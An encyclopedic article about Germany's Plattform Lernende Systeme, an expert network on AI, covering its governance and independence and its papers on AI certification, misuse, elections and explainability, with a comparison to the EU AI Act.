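# Plattform Lernende Systeme: Germany's expert platform for artificial intelligence

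## Founding in 2017 and how the platform is run

Plattform Lernende Systeme (German for "learning systems platform") is a network of about 200 experts on artificial intelligence from German universities, research institutes, companies, public authorities and associations. Germany's federal research ministry set it up in 2017. acatech, the National Academy of Science and Engineering, coordinates it from Munich and Berlin. The members, who work unpaid, meet in seven working groups and write papers on how AI should be developed, tested and used. They also speak at trade fairs and public events.

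Plattform Lernende Systeme can advise and explain, but it cannot make rules, fund research or penalise companies that ignore its recommendations. Its proposals take effect only if a ministry, legislature, standards body or company adopts them. The platform's *Concentrating knowledge, illustrating perspectives* describes the network as "a forum for exchange and cooperation". Its *Mission statement* defines the "learning systems" in its name as machines, robots and software that learn from data and then carry out abstractly described tasks without a programmer specifying each step.

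### The founding

The proposal for the platform came from acatech and an expert group on autonomous systems within the High-Tech Forum, a body that advised the federal government on innovation policy. The group had drawn up recommendations on factory production, road and rail transport, and smart homes. Johanna Wanka, then research minister, announced the platform in May 2017, on the day the Forum handed its recommendations to the government. The steering committee first met the same day.

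According to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *BMBF launches Platform for Learning Systems*, Wanka argued that the country first had to learn what such systems can do and where they are weak. Research therefore had to cover ethical, social and legal questions as well as technical ones. Only then could people make "fact-based decisions" about what to use and where to draw limits. The ministry presented the new network as a second platform modelled on the existing Plattform Industrie 4.0 for digitally networked manufacturing. The network's main practical purpose was closer cooperation between research and industry, which partly explains who received the first seats.

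The complete committee had ten members. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Innovation boost through artificial intelligence*, Wanka and acatech's president, Dieter Spath, chaired it. Three other members were the heads of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft (a large applied research organisation), the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The remaining five came from the chip maker Infineon, the car supplier Continental, the consultancy Accenture and two young software firms, RapidMiner and Webdata Solutions. The working groups were to begin in October 2017.

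A flyer from Plattform Lernende Systeme (2018) sets out seven aims. Five concern method: to strengthen skills, promote public dialogue, develop scenarios for the use of AI, encourage joint research and bring different perspectives together "as an independent broker". The sixth is a social goal, to shape learning systems for a good, just and responsible life together. The last, to position Germany as a leading supplier of the technology, is industrial policy. The platform therefore took it as given from the start that Germany should want more AI, and its members debate the conditions.

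### Who runs it

The federal research minister and the president of acatech jointly chair the steering committee, so the chairs have changed with new governments and academy presidents. The current chairs are Dorothee Bär, minister since May 2025, and Claudia Eckert, who took over from Jan Wörner on 1 July 2025 (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2025). Eckert is a computer security researcher who heads a Fraunhofer institute, and she had belonged to the platform's working group on security, law and ethics since 2017.

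The research ministry appoints all members of the steering committee, which decides the platform's strategy and topics. The committee meets about twice a year; its seventeenth meeting, in June 2026, dealt with the federal AI roadmap (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2026). Plattform Lernende Systeme's *KI verantwortlich gestalten* (2025), the progress report for 2024 and 2025, lists 14 members. Eight work for companies: SAP, Bosch, Infineon, Continental, DeepL, RapidMiner, Vistex and the prosthetics maker Ottobock. Four come from research, one is the minister, and one, the former Accenture manager Frank Riemensperger, is listed without an affiliation. By January 2026, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Steering committee* no longer listed Continental, leaving seven company members out of 13.

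Five of the ten people on the committee in 2017 were still members eight years later, though some had changed employers.

The working groups sit below the committee, and the platform regards them as its core. acatech's *Lernende Systeme* divides them into four that address questions common to all uses of AI (groups 1 to 4) and three that each cover a field of application (groups 5 to 7). Group 3 has two subgroups with separate heads.

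| Group | Field | One of its questions for 2024/2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technological enablers and data science | Who needs what explained about an AI system, and what for? |
| 2 | Work, qualification and human-machine interaction | On what basis may an AI system give employees instructions? |
| 3, first subgroup | IT security and privacy | How can developers use data in line with EU data protection law? |
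| 3, second subgroup | Law and ethics | How can the justice system use AI for the common good? |
| 4 | Innovation, business models and processes | Which new business models does generative AI open up? |
| 5 | Mobility and intelligent transport systems | How does trust in AI-based mobility come about? |
| 6 | Health care, medical technology and care | How can AI relieve staff in everyday care? |
| 7 | Learning robotic systems | What technical conditions must learning robots meet to work safely? |

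In 2018, Group 7 covered "hostile-to-life environments", meaning the deep sea, outer space and contaminated sites, where robots could take over work too dangerous for people. It now covers learning robots in general, though its members still include a specialist from Germany's nuclear emergency service and another from a fire service institute.

Each group or subgroup has two heads. Of the 16, four work for companies (Infineon, the car supplier Aumovio, Siemens Mobility and the medical technology firm Dräger) and 12 for universities, research institutes or, in one case, a hospital. Academics lead most of the groups that write the papers, while companies hold most of the seats on the steering committee, which chooses the platform's direction.

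The managing office at acatech coordinates the platform's work. It has about 14 staff, most of whom look after particular working groups or handle publications, events and the press. The office also keeps an online map of AI in Germany, the *KI-Landkarte*, which in September 2025 listed 1,260 applications, 331 research institutions and 733 degree programmes. Companies and institutes can submit their own entries, according to the science news service idw. The platform does not guarantee that the map is complete, so it is more useful as a directory than as a source of statistics.

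### From a working group to a paper

A paper on explainable AI illustrates how the platform's publications usually come about. Explainable AI aims to make a system's output understandable to the people who build it, use it or are affected by its decisions. Group 1, led by the computer scientists Ute Schmid of Bamberg and Volker Tresp of Munich, made the subject one of its central questions for 2024 and 2025. Members asked who should receive which explanation, how and for what purpose. They also asked whether engineers could use explanations to improve systems, and what generative AI would change. A member of the managing office coordinates the group's work. In June 2025 the platform published the result in its free online library as a white paper, *Nachvollziehbare KI* ("comprehensible AI"), subtitled "explaining, for whom, what and what for".

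Plattform Lernende Systeme's description of its office's work does not mention the ministry approving drafts before publication. The office takes suggestions from the steering committee and results from the groups, and prepares them for specialists, journalists and the public. If the ministry influences a paper, it more likely does so at the start, when the steering committee, whose members it appoints, suggests subjects.

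The platform's main format is the white paper, a longer text written by members of one or more working groups that carries the groups' names. In July 2024, for example, groups 1 and 3 together produced one on running AI close to the user's device. An impulse paper (*Impulspapier*) is shorter and gives the views of its named authors, not those of the platform. Readers can easily miss this difference when a newspaper or a ministry writes that "the platform recommends" something, and it matters for reading the 2020 and 2021 proposals on certifying AI systems. An impulse paper shows that a few experts in the network hold a view, but not that the other members share it.

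The platform's publications for 2024 and 2025 include ten white papers, two impulse papers and two short explainers under the title *KI Kompakt*. Steering committee members sometimes write papers themselves, such as a position paper on resilience and digital sovereignty that was announced through idw. Papers of this kind come closest to a statement by the platform's leadership.

The platform published less at first. When the Green parliamentary group questioned the government about the platform in spring 2019, it complained that only two of the seven groups had put any results online, and those were two-page scenarios.

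### How independent is the "independent broker"?

The platform has described itself as an independent broker since its early days, and the 2025 progress report repeats the phrase. On its face, the claim is hard to reconcile with the research ministry's role. The ministry founded the platform, funds it and selects its steering committee, and the minister is a co-chair.

The government put the ministry's early budget for the platform at about €6.6 million over a five-year funding period, or some €1.3 million a year, in its reply to the Greens, printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, in *Umsetzung der KI-Strategie durch das Bundesministerium für Bildung und Forschung* (2019). The Greens had asked for a breakdown by item but received only the total. acatech, which supplies the other chair and the office, receives much more public money across all its projects. Its entry in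 the lobby register of the Deutscher Bundestag (2024) shows roughly €13.5 million in project funding from the federal and state governments in 2022, and no gifts above €20,000 that year.

Companies are the other possible source of pressure. They hold more than half the seats on the steering committee, and several of them build or sell AI systems, so they have a direct interest in how strictly the state regulates AI. No trade union, consumer association or welfare organisation has a seat. When the Greens also asked about this, the government answered that it had chosen committee members and group heads for their expertise, and that unions and "actors from society" represented civil society elsewhere in the platform. This does not really answer the objection, because unions and consumer associations have experts of their own, and a seat in a working group gives them less influence over the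 choice of subjects than a seat on the committee would.

Unions and welfare organisations do have seats in the working groups. Group 2, on work, includes people from IG Metall and ver.di, two of the largest German unions, and from the union confederation DGB, as well as a representative of the employers' confederation. Group 6, on health, has two members from the Catholic welfare association Caritas, one from ver.di and one from BAG Selbsthilfe, an umbrella organisation for disabled and chronically ill people. These four are a minority of the group's 27 members, nine of whom come from companies, but they take part in debates over the text. The working groups also include public officials, among them the data protection commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein and an employee of the federal agency that licenses medicines. No group's membership list includes a consumer association, which is strange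 for a body so concerned with public trust.

Unpaid membership only partly supports the platform's claim to independence. Experts don't depend on the platform for income and can leave without loss. But someone, usually the member's employer, has to pay for their time, and a car supplier or a university can spare a specialist more easily than a patients' group can.

A better test would be whether the platform tells its founder unwelcome things. In a small example from the 2025 progress report, Tresp, the head of group 1, says in an interview that Germany needs far more professorships, more research funding and better access to computing power, and that existing initiatives must grow substantially. This is criticism of federal policy in a publication that opens with a greeting from the minister. But a research ministry can accept such criticism, since it amounts to a request for a larger research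 budget.

The platform is independent only in the sense that no university, company or union owns it, which lets it broker between them. It is not independent of the ministry in the way that a court of auditors or a privately endowed institute would be. Its papers should be read like any expert advice commissioned by a government, as often well informed but less reliable on whether that government's policy is right.

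In 2019, the Greens asked whether the government planned an outside evaluation of the platform. According to the Bundestag record, the government replied that the platform contributes to a discussion between science, business, politics and society, and that indicators cannot measure such a contribution.

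## 2020 to 2021: which AI systems should be certified

Certification means that an independent third party confirms, usually for a limited time, that a product or system meets set standards. It is the strictest form of conformity assessment, which covers any check of a product against requirements, including checks by the maker or buyer. Between April 2020 and November 2021, members of the platform wrote three papers on which AI systems need certification and how to test a product that may change after the test.

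### The open questions of April 2020

*Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen* (April 2020), by the University of Tübingen ethicist Jessica Heesen and five co-authors, set out the difficulties. It is an impulse paper, so it gives the views of those six people, who drew on interviews with experts from research institutes and from companies such as ABB, Bosch and Infineon.

Their main worry was that a certificate reflects a system only as it was on the day of testing. A system that keeps learning from new data can behave differently a month later, and its makers cannot always foresee how. Stopping the learning before the sale does not fully solve this, because the surroundings can change while the system stays the same (engineers call this concept drift), or a worn sensor can start to supply bad data. Ordinary software also changes with every update, as the authors concede, but its maker knows what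 it has altered, whereas with a learning system someone may first have to find out what has changed.

The breadth of the test was another problem. A single test for all AI would be too general to reveal much about any one product, while separate tests for every sector and method could produce a confusing number of certificates and certifying bodies. The paper ends with nine open questions, including what should be certified, when, by whom, by which criteria and in how much detail.

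The authors still wanted certification because they expected it to create trust and so increase the use of AI. The platform's steering committee made a similar case the same year in *Zukunftsfähigkeit mit KI sichern* (2020), its position paper on resilience and digital sovereignty. The paper presents certification as a stimulus for using AI safely and for the common good, and describes trustworthy AI as a possible competitive advantage for European products. The platform calls AI trustworthy if it is explainable, non-discriminatory, reliable, secure against manipulation and lawful in its use of data. Heesen and her co-authors were less sure of the commercial benefit. They did not know whether certified products would sell, since uncertified rivals could be cheaper, reach the market sooner and still be good.

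### Criticality

*Zertifizierung von KI-Systemen* (November 2020), a white paper with the same main title, gave a fuller answer seven months later. Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel wrote it with 17 others. Its 20 authors include six people from companies and one from the union confederation DGB. The white paper bases the need for a certificate on criticality, a measure of the dangers an AI system could pose in a given use. The higher the criticality, the stronger the case for regulation. The use matters as much as the software because the same system can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

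They took the idea from two texts published in 2019. In the first, the computer scientists Katharina Zweig and Tobias Krafft proposed sorting automated decision systems into five classes, ranging from no duties to a ban, based on how much damage a system could do to individuals and society and whether people could have a wrong decision corrected or reviewed. The Data Ethics Commission, an expert body appointed by the federal government, then built on this model in its report.

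In the platform's version, an assessor begins with the harm a system could do in its setting, both to human life and to other things the law protects, such as the environment, privacy and fair treatment. The assessor also considers how severe the harm would be, how many places use the system, how long the harm would last and whether anyone could contain it. Links to other systems usually raise criticality, because an error can spread through them and become harder to undo, but they can also lower it if the other systems' safeguards cover this one.

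The assessor then considers how much freedom people have to act. People have more freedom if they can avoid the system, switch off some of its functions or choose a rival product, and if they have the information to do so in practice. A system that makes more decisions on its own leaves them less freedom.

Criticality therefore rises as the possible harm grows and as people have less room to act. Heesen and colleagues warn against calculating it mechanically from these two factors, because a risk of death weighs heavily even when an operator has many ways to intervene.

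The paper uses a robot vacuum cleaner to show that autonomy alone does not determine how critical a system is. The robot works unsupervised, and its owners may be unable to intervene while they are out, but in a private home this can be quite harmless. If the robot also collects data about the household and passes them to the manufacturer or others, its criticality rises, although it is no more autonomous than before. A well-secured robot that allows little human intervention may even do less damage than a less autonomous one in the same job.

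From this the authors derive a ladder, on which the state takes a larger part at each step.

| Criticality | Who checks, and how | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | No check is compulsory; makers can adopt codes, seals or a voluntary certificate | Spam filter, plagiarism software |
| | The state requires makers to commit themselves to rules, or suppliers and users to check compliance between them | None given |
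| | The state requires companies to agree on criteria, and an accredited third party checks them | None given |
| | An accredited third party certifies the system against standards | Algorithm that allocates university places |
| | A state body certifies the system against standards | Credit scoring by firms with great market power |
| | The system needs official approval, after a check against legal requirements | Self-driving cars in road traffic |
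| Highest | The state restricts or bans the use | Remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by their face or other bodily features |

The authors expect many systems to stay on the lowest step. The middle steps are less convincing. A state body would certify credit scoring by powerful firms, apparently because customers cannot easily go elsewhere. University applicants cannot choose a different allocation algorithm either, yet a private certifier would be enough for that system.

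If the state wants to require certification or approval for an AI system, it assesses how critical the system is or decides who does. The company or the developers make that assessment when certification is voluntary. So until the state has regulated a particular use, the company that profits from it also judges how critical it is.

### What to test, and when

Heesen and colleagues distinguish between certifying products and certifying processes. Product certification covers what the finished product does and how it works, which can include the algorithm, the training data, the specification and the effects on people and the environment. Process certification covers how a company develops, introduces and maintains a system. On discrimination, a product tester would examine whether the system treats people fairly, while a process tester would look for internal controls against unfair treatment.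 They recommend product certification or a mixture of both. That seems right, since a company with good controls can still build an unfair product. They are sceptical about certifying individual developers because the cost may be out of proportion to the result.

Every certification would have to cover six minimum criteria:

- transparency, traceability and clear responsibility
- functional safety and reliability
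- avoidance of unintended harm to other systems, people and the environment
- equal treatment and freedom from discrimination
- protection of privacy and personality
- self-determination, which includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what part humans play in its decisions

Some of the questions under these headings are concrete, such as whether an operator can safely stop an AI-controlled process, which a tester could check with a trial run. Others are very broad, such as whether the system acts justly. Answering these would require an agreed measure, which the white paper does not provide.

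Makers who want to do more can opt for "Certification Plus", which adds open interfaces, user-friendliness and good working conditions, sustainability, and labels and limits on what the system does. It is surprising that the labels are voluntary, since a buyer who does not know where a system stops working properly can hardly use it safely.

The white paper also outlines how to certify systems that keep learning. Testers could start early, with the specification, so that developers know the requirements in time. The main product test comes at delivery, before the system reaches the market. A system that keeps learning is tested again when it enters service, especially in critical fields, and then at regular intervals, much like the roadworthiness inspections for cars in Germany. The intervals can grow longer if the system works without irregularities, or if its maker can prove that further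 learning will not make it less safe.

For the repeat test, the authors suggest a "freeze" procedure, in which the tester keeps a copy of the old version and compares it with the current one to see whether and how the system has changed. This addresses the problem raised in April 2020, but it only detects changes after they have happened, so a system that goes wrong a week after an inspection could stay in use until the next one. The authors propose separate rules for planned changes. If a manufacturer replaces a car's lane-keeping assistant, for example, testers might recertify only that part, provided they also consider how it works with the rest of the car.

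### Objections to the scheme

The 2020 papers themselves raise the main objections to certification, including its cost. The fixed price of a certificate is a heavier burden for start-ups and small firms than for large companies, and could keep the smaller ones out of the market. To reduce this burden, the papers propose exempting uncritical systems from any obligation, limiting repeat tests to the parts that have changed, and setting lower hurdles for products whose development process is already certified. A maker's own benchmark results might sometimes be enough for a repeat test. These steps would save money, but the white paper contains no estimate of how much, and a start-up with a single highly critical product would still have to pay for the full first test.

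The lack of standards was a more immediate obstacle. Certifiers need something to test against, and in November 2020 hardly any recognised AI standards were precise enough. Heesen and colleagues say that existing test bodies and authorities could not yet certify AI systems. Many also lacked expertise and suitable tools, and nobody can check terabytes of code by hand. Heesen and colleagues want public money for pilot tests and test sites, and closer cooperation between test bodies and research institutes. They also want certifiers to update their criteria regularly as the technology changes. All this would take years, and until then the steps of the ladder that depend on standards could not be put into practice.

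The most serious weakness is that the white paper sets no thresholds between the levels. It leaves regulators to set them after a public debate and scientific studies of many cases. This is reasonable, because how much risk a society accepts is a political question, but it means that a company with a new product could not use the levels to find out its duties.

### The 2021 paper on criticality

The European Commission proposed its own scheme in April 2021. *Kritikalität von KI-Systemen in ihren jeweiligen Anwendungskontexten* (November 2021) examined it. Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel wrote the paper with 12 others, including Zweig and Krafft. The proposal divided systems into four classes. It would ban systems with unacceptable risk, require high-risk systems to meet requirements before sale, impose transparency duties on low-risk systems, and add no new duties for the rest. A system could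 count as high-risk because it was a safety component in a product that already needed a third-party check, or because its use was on a list covering fields such as education, employment and policing. The proposal included ten criteria for judging whether other systems in those fields carried a comparable risk.

The authors accept the basic approach and call it a promising solution. This doesn't show that the platform influenced the Commission, which had already suggested a risk-based approach in February 2020, before the platform's first paper on certification. The authors mainly criticize the list, and want each system to be assessed in its setting rather than everything in a given field being classed as high-risk.

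They also find the ten criteria incomplete. The Commission counted a system's users, but they would also count how often people use it, since each use is another chance for something to go wrong. They add how long a dangerous situation lasts and how well people can control it, which becomes harder as systems are more closely linked. On people's room to act, they add whether people can opt out or change settings, whether they can make an informed choice in practice, and the state of the market. A customer can return a wrong online order, but a fatal crash can't be undone, and customers can't leave a bad provider if it has a monopoly.

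The paper's subtitle calls criticality a necessary but not sufficient building block for trustworthiness. Systems need to be assessed before use because people who suffer harm often lack the knowledge and means to defend themselves afterwards, but this is not enough, since nobody can foresee all the harm a learning system may do. In the same paper Werner Damm, a safety researcher in Oldenburg, explains that engineers using the usual methods can trace how the failure of one part might lead to an accident. They cannot calculate how likely this is, because no reliable method exists for estimating how often a learning system will misjudge a case. Heesen and colleagues therefore want measures that take effect after something has gone wrong, such as quick and simple complaint procedures, consumer protection and clear liability. They say lawmakers should establish these before a system goes into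 use.

Peter Dabrock, an ethicist in Erlangen and one of the paper's co-authors, doubts that criticality is of much use even as a first step. In an interview printed in the paper, he argues that if both the learning and the setting determine criticality, regulators must either follow every change with very dense rules, which will hold back innovation, or rely mainly on liability and consumer protection, which leaves it unclear what the criticality levels add. He also fears that a certificate based on the levels would give a false assurance of safety, to the detriment of the people whose data the system uses. The paper's conclusion calls for more research and better methods, but these do not remove his dilemma. A case-by-case assessment is more accurate than a list, but someone has to make it for every system and repeat it when the setting changes.

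### Comparison with the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's regulation on AI adopted in 2024, keeps the list that the platform's authors had criticised. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that must already undergo a third-party check under other EU law. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight fields. The provider, normally the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, determines whether it is high-risk. The provider can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but must document its reasons. It cannot exempt systems that profile people.

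Article 7 contains criteria close to the platform's, including whether a human can override the system and whether people can opt out of the result or reverse it. But the Commission applies these criteria when it changes the list, and nobody has to assess each product against them. This makes the law cruder than the platform's scheme and much easier to use.

The larger difference is who checks the systems. Under Article 43, providers in seven of the eight listed fields assess their own. These fields cover the allocation of university places, for which the white paper proposed an independent certifier, and credit scoring, for which it proposed a state body. In both cases the platform, which has many company members, had asked for stricter control than the EU later imposed. An outside body is compulsory only for certain biometric systems, and only if the provider has not fully applied recognised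 standards or specifications. Existing third-party checks on products such as medical devices continue.

The results are closer at the two ends of the ladder. The law sets no special duties for spam filters, and self-driving cars remain mainly under the EU's vehicle approval rules. The law bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, with exceptions such as searching for missing people. It also gives people a right to complain to an authority and, for some high-risk decisions, a right to an explanation, which meets part of the demand for remedies after the event.

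The law requires systems that keep learning to be reassessed after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial, so a system can keep learning within those limits without being reassessed. Systems certified by an outside body must still be reassessed when the certificate expires, after four or five years at most. The white paper had proposed regular inspections instead.

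## 2022 to 2025: misuse, generative AI and the AI Act in practice

The certification papers dealt mostly with AI systems that fail or treat people unfairly in ordinary use. From 2022, members of the platform also wrote about people who use AI to cause harm on purpose, and later about chatbots, faked recordings and the prospect of machines as intelligent as humans.

### Protecting AI systems from misuse

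In March 2022 the working group on security, law and ethics and the working group on hostile environments published a joint white paper, *KI-Systeme schützen, Missbrauch verhindern* ("protecting AI systems, preventing misuse"), by Beyerer, Müller-Quade and co-authors. It defines misuse as using a system against its purpose in a way that violates fundamental values, such as health, freedom, privacy or the environment. For example, a football coach could use a program that detects unusual movements on video to spot a slightly injured player. This is not what the program was designed for, but it harms no one. If a state used the same program to track a minority, that would be misuse. The definition fails to cover systems that a government builds for repression, because repression is their purpose.

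The paper advises developers to ask what needs protection, which attacks are conceivable, and which defences are possible, proportionate and lawful. It applies these questions to seven invented scenarios, each with a good and a bad outcome.

| Misuse | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| A patient has a hacker falsify his laboratory data to move up the waiting list for a kidney | Logs of all changes and queries, explanations of the algorithm's results, independent monitoring of waiting lists |
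| Terrorists steer a driverless car into a crowd | Detection of unusual behaviour, fixed rules that protect people, a manual switch to a safe state |
| An attacker falsifies traffic data to divert driverless cars and cause jams | Detection of unusual data, security built in from the design stage |
| A militant group attaches explosives to underwater drones in the port of Rotterdam | Monitoring of the drones' route and weight, regular scans of their hulls |
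| Hackers make security drones descend on a football crowd | A separate, certified set of safety rules |
| Criminals imitate a chief executive's writing style so that staff open an infected email | AI-based spam filters, staff training |
| An employer uses data from self-learning tools to monitor individual workers | Anonymous data, strict access rights, agreements with the works council |

In the kidney scenario, the hacker's software keeps adjusting the patient's data until the algorithm calculates a compatibility of at least 95 per cent with an available organ. The laboratory becomes suspicious because the queries arrive at night and one source keeps sending almost identical genetic data. The algorithm's explanation shows that the patient has been on the list only briefly, and his doctor confirms that his kidneys still work fairly well. A conventional blood test then reveals a high risk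 of rejection, and the organ goes to someone else. Several of these defences depend on staff being willing to question a high compatibility score.

The drone scenario relies more on technology. Malware changes the drones' value for sea level, so they try to descend by 200 metres. Ultrasonic or radar sensors trigger a separate set of rules in time to keep the drones at least five metres from people. Ideally, another manufacturer builds this safeguard and the drone's main software cannot change it. The paper concludes that the safeguard protects the spectators because nobody can reprogram it. This is too confident, since an attacker might deceive the sensors instead. The paper warns elsewhere that attackers can jam or deceive the location systems that keep drones out of forbidden areas.

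The workplace scenario differs from the other six because the culprit is the company that runs the system. An employer who wants to watch individual workers can switch off the technical safeguards, so the agreement with the works council matters most here. The paper also suggests federated learning, in which each device trains on its own data and passes on only the resulting model. According to the paper, companies could then do without anonymous data and without limiting the data they collect. This is poor advice because a trained model can reveal facts about the people whose data it learned from, and EU data protection law requires companies to limit what they collect whichever training method they choose.

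Beyerer and Müller-Quade want European lawmakers to settle the liability of everyone involved when someone misuses a system, from the developer to the repair shop and the user. They also want outside bodies to check selected systems regularly for possible misuse, even after approval, especially in energy, transport and medicine. This adds to the certification scheme of 2020, since testers would have to think like attackers as well as check that the product works. They say companies should report suspected espionage and sabotage to the police, and researchers should examine consumer products for weaknesses. They admit that testing and organisational measures are often expensive, but consider them indispensable for systems that could do great damage.

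### Generative AI and elections

The email scenario relied on language models that could imitate a person's style, several months before ChatGPT made such models widely known. *KI im Superwahljahr 2024* (Bieber, Heesen and colleagues, July 2024) examined how such models could affect elections in a year when more than four billion people in about 40 countries were due to vote.

Some of the harm is unintentional. The white paper prints a chat from April 2024 in which a user born on 8 May 2008 asks ChatGPT whether they can vote in Germany in the European election on 9 June. ChatGPT answers no and gives the minimum age as 18. Germany had lowered the age to 16 for this election, and the user would turn 16 a month before the vote. Before the state elections of 2023, the research groups AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics had found a chatbot that invented poll results and assigned leading candidates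 in Hesse to the wrong parties. Bieber and colleagues fear that people will not check such answers, because they tend to trust a computer's judgement more than a human's.

Deepfakes are convincing fake images, recordings or videos, and they can be used to deceive voters. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a recording appeared on Facebook in which a party leader and a journalist seemed to discuss buying votes. Both denied it at once, but election rules restricted what politicians and media could say so close to the vote, which made the fake hard to correct. In New Hampshire, voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

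The spring 2024 paper reports that there was too little data to say whether AI had changed any election result, and describes such an effect as unlikely. It predicts indirect effects, especially a loss of trust in politics and journalism. It also suggests that the social networks that spread false reports may be a bigger problem than the AI that helps to produce them. One of its examples supports this caution about AI's influence. In 2022 someone posing as the mayor of Kyiv held calls with the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna, and a later analysis concluded that the caller had probably not used generative AI.

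They still call for countermeasures because the attempt to deceive voters already violates democratic standards, whether or not it works. Their most far-reaching proposal is that platforms should block accounts that spread political falsehoods on a large scale, or limit their reach, because deleting single posts comes too late once people have shared them in private groups. They acknowledge that this interferes with freedom of expression and needs strict legal safeguards. However, with no measured effect on elections, it is hard to judge how much interference would be proportionate.

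The technical measures are less contentious, but the white paper describes limits to each. Publishers can attach a cryptographic signature to show where a recording comes from. This helps confirm genuine material but does little to expose fakes, because a forger will leave the signature out. Watermarks can identify AI-generated content if nobody can remove or forge them. Detection software looks for traces such as irregular lip movements, but forgers can adapt to it, so neither side stays ahead for long.

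For these reasons the paper also calls for better training for journalists and more teaching about AI in schools and adult education. It argues that the state and the platforms must not leave the defence of elections to individual citizens. In an interview with idw, Heesen instead emphasised that fair elections depend on good journalism and on independent and varied media, which can identify and correct falsehoods. According to the paper, AI could also help voters. A reliable chatbot with access to current information could answer their questions about party programmes or put the programmes into simple language.

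### What to explain, and to whom

If a chatbot gets the voting age wrong, its user can look up the correct age but cannot see why the model made the mistake. Even developers often cannot trace how a large neural network reaches its results. In June 2025, *Nachvollziehbare KI* (Samek, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem. In an article in Plattform Lernende Systeme's 2025 progress report, Wojciech Samek, a professor of machine learning in Berlin, also argued for explanations of AI results.

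Samek argues that even thorough testing can miss what an AI system has really learned. He is answering the common objection that such testing should be enough, since people take some medicines without anyone fully understanding how they work. His example is an image classifier that did well in tests at recognising horses. Explanation methods revealed that it was responding to a copyright watermark that appeared on many of the horse pictures. The error stays hidden as long as the test pictures carry the same watermark, and comes to light when someone submits a horse picture without it or a picture of something else with it.

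Layer-wise relevance propagation is one method that can reveal such an error. It starts with the system's answer and works backwards through the network layer by layer, giving a larger share of the credit to neurons that contributed more. At the end every pixel has a value, so a person can see whether the horse or the watermark was decisive.

This explains a single decision. Later methods show what individual neurons respond to, and the newest try to determine the function of every part of a model. Testers could then check automatically whether a system for detecting skin cancer follows the rule that doctors use to assess moles. This could help with testing bodies' lack of suitable tools, a problem the certification paper raised in 2020.

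The white paper distinguishes between explanation methods for different groups of people because their needs differ. A developer looking for a flaw can work with a map of pixels, but a doctor needs reasons in medical terms to decide on a treatment, and someone whose application a system has rejected needs grounds they can dispute. According to a summary by BIFOLD, a Berlin AI research institute, the paper advises researchers to build tools for inspecting and controlling large models, and for correcting them without retraining them. Universities should teach explanation methods as part of engineering, and companies could use them to make internal communication easier and to stand out from competitors.

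The explanations these methods produce can be hard to judge. Anyone can see that a watermark is the wrong reason to recognise a horse, but only a specialist could say whether the highlighted area of a tissue sample makes sense. Even the specialist may be unsure if the system has found a pattern that medicine doesn't yet know. An unfamiliar reason is not always wrong. Samek mentions, for example, that explainable models have helped researchers discover a new class of antibiotics.

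### The AI Act and medical devices

In medicine, the AI Act also applies alongside an older set of strict rules. The impulse paper *KI-Verordnung* (Budde, Hiltawsky et al., September 2025) discusses what the Act means for medical devices, including what its subtitle calls "challenges and open questions".

According to BVMed (2026), the German medical technology association, the EU's device regulations already cover the risks of medical software but do not explicitly address risks specific to AI. The AI Act adds requirements on health, safety and fundamental rights, and a device that contains high-risk AI must meet both sets of rules. For example, a company that sells software for reading X-rays must show under the device rules that its product is safe and works, and under the Act that its training data are relevant and representative.

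According to Plattform Lernende Systeme, small and medium-sized companies make up 93 per cent of the German medical technology industry, and the double requirements are a considerable challenge for them and for start-ups. As with certificates, small manufacturers face as much paperwork for a device as large ones do.

Budde and Hiltawsky seek to reconcile patient safety with innovation. They deal separately with explainability and with devices that keep learning after sale, for which the rules have long been unclear. In 2022 Beyerer and Müller-Quade had noted that there was no tested and generally binding procedure for assessing self-learning medical devices. They warned that checking every product by hand would hold up progress, and proposed automatic quality control, in which a system regularly processes selected test cases. Such checks would suit small makers because a computer can repeat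 them cheaply, but the test cases and the acceptable error rate would first have to be agreed.

Two members gave their opinion of the Act as a whole in the 2025 progress report. Ruth Janal, a law professor in Bayreuth, considers the approach sensible in principle because most uses of AI need no check in advance. She also defends the list of high-risk fields because it is based on a system's purpose, not its technology, so it does not go out of date with every new method, and because the Commission can extend it. Heesen, who belongs to the same working group as Janal, had criticised the list with her co-authors in 2021, so the platform has no single view on it.

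Corina Apachiţe, who heads AI at the car supplier Aumovio and co-heads the group on business models, expects the Act to strengthen trust in products and give companies that comply early an advantage. But the documentation adds to existing duties and could make products more expensive. Because car development is slow and AI changes quickly, she also sees a risk that a product will be out of date by the time production starts. Part of that problem would exist without the Act.

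Both see the Act as a possible advantage for Europe, but Apachiţe is concerned about the cost to companies of complying with it. Janal is concerned that some companies will not comply. She says the Act applies to American and Chinese developers who offer their systems in the EU, but international technology companies have often ignored European data protection and competition law. She therefore calls for effective enforcement and a stronger European AI industry. She also points out that the Act requires representative training data, which EU data protection law sometimes prevents developers from using.

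Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duties for high-risk systems were to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### Artificial general intelligence

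In September 2025 the platform published a short explainer on artificial general intelligence (AGI). It describes AGI as AI that can fully reproduce or simulate human intelligence and also attains consciousness and intentions of its own. Some researchers expect to reach it by scaling, or giving models ever more data and computing power. Others prefer hybrid systems that combine learning from data with stored knowledge and logical rules. The explainer favours neither approach, and argues that the vagueness of the term distorts public debate.

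Its own definition adds to the confusion. Few people could agree on how to test a machine for consciousness, and a system could transform the economy or do great harm without being conscious.

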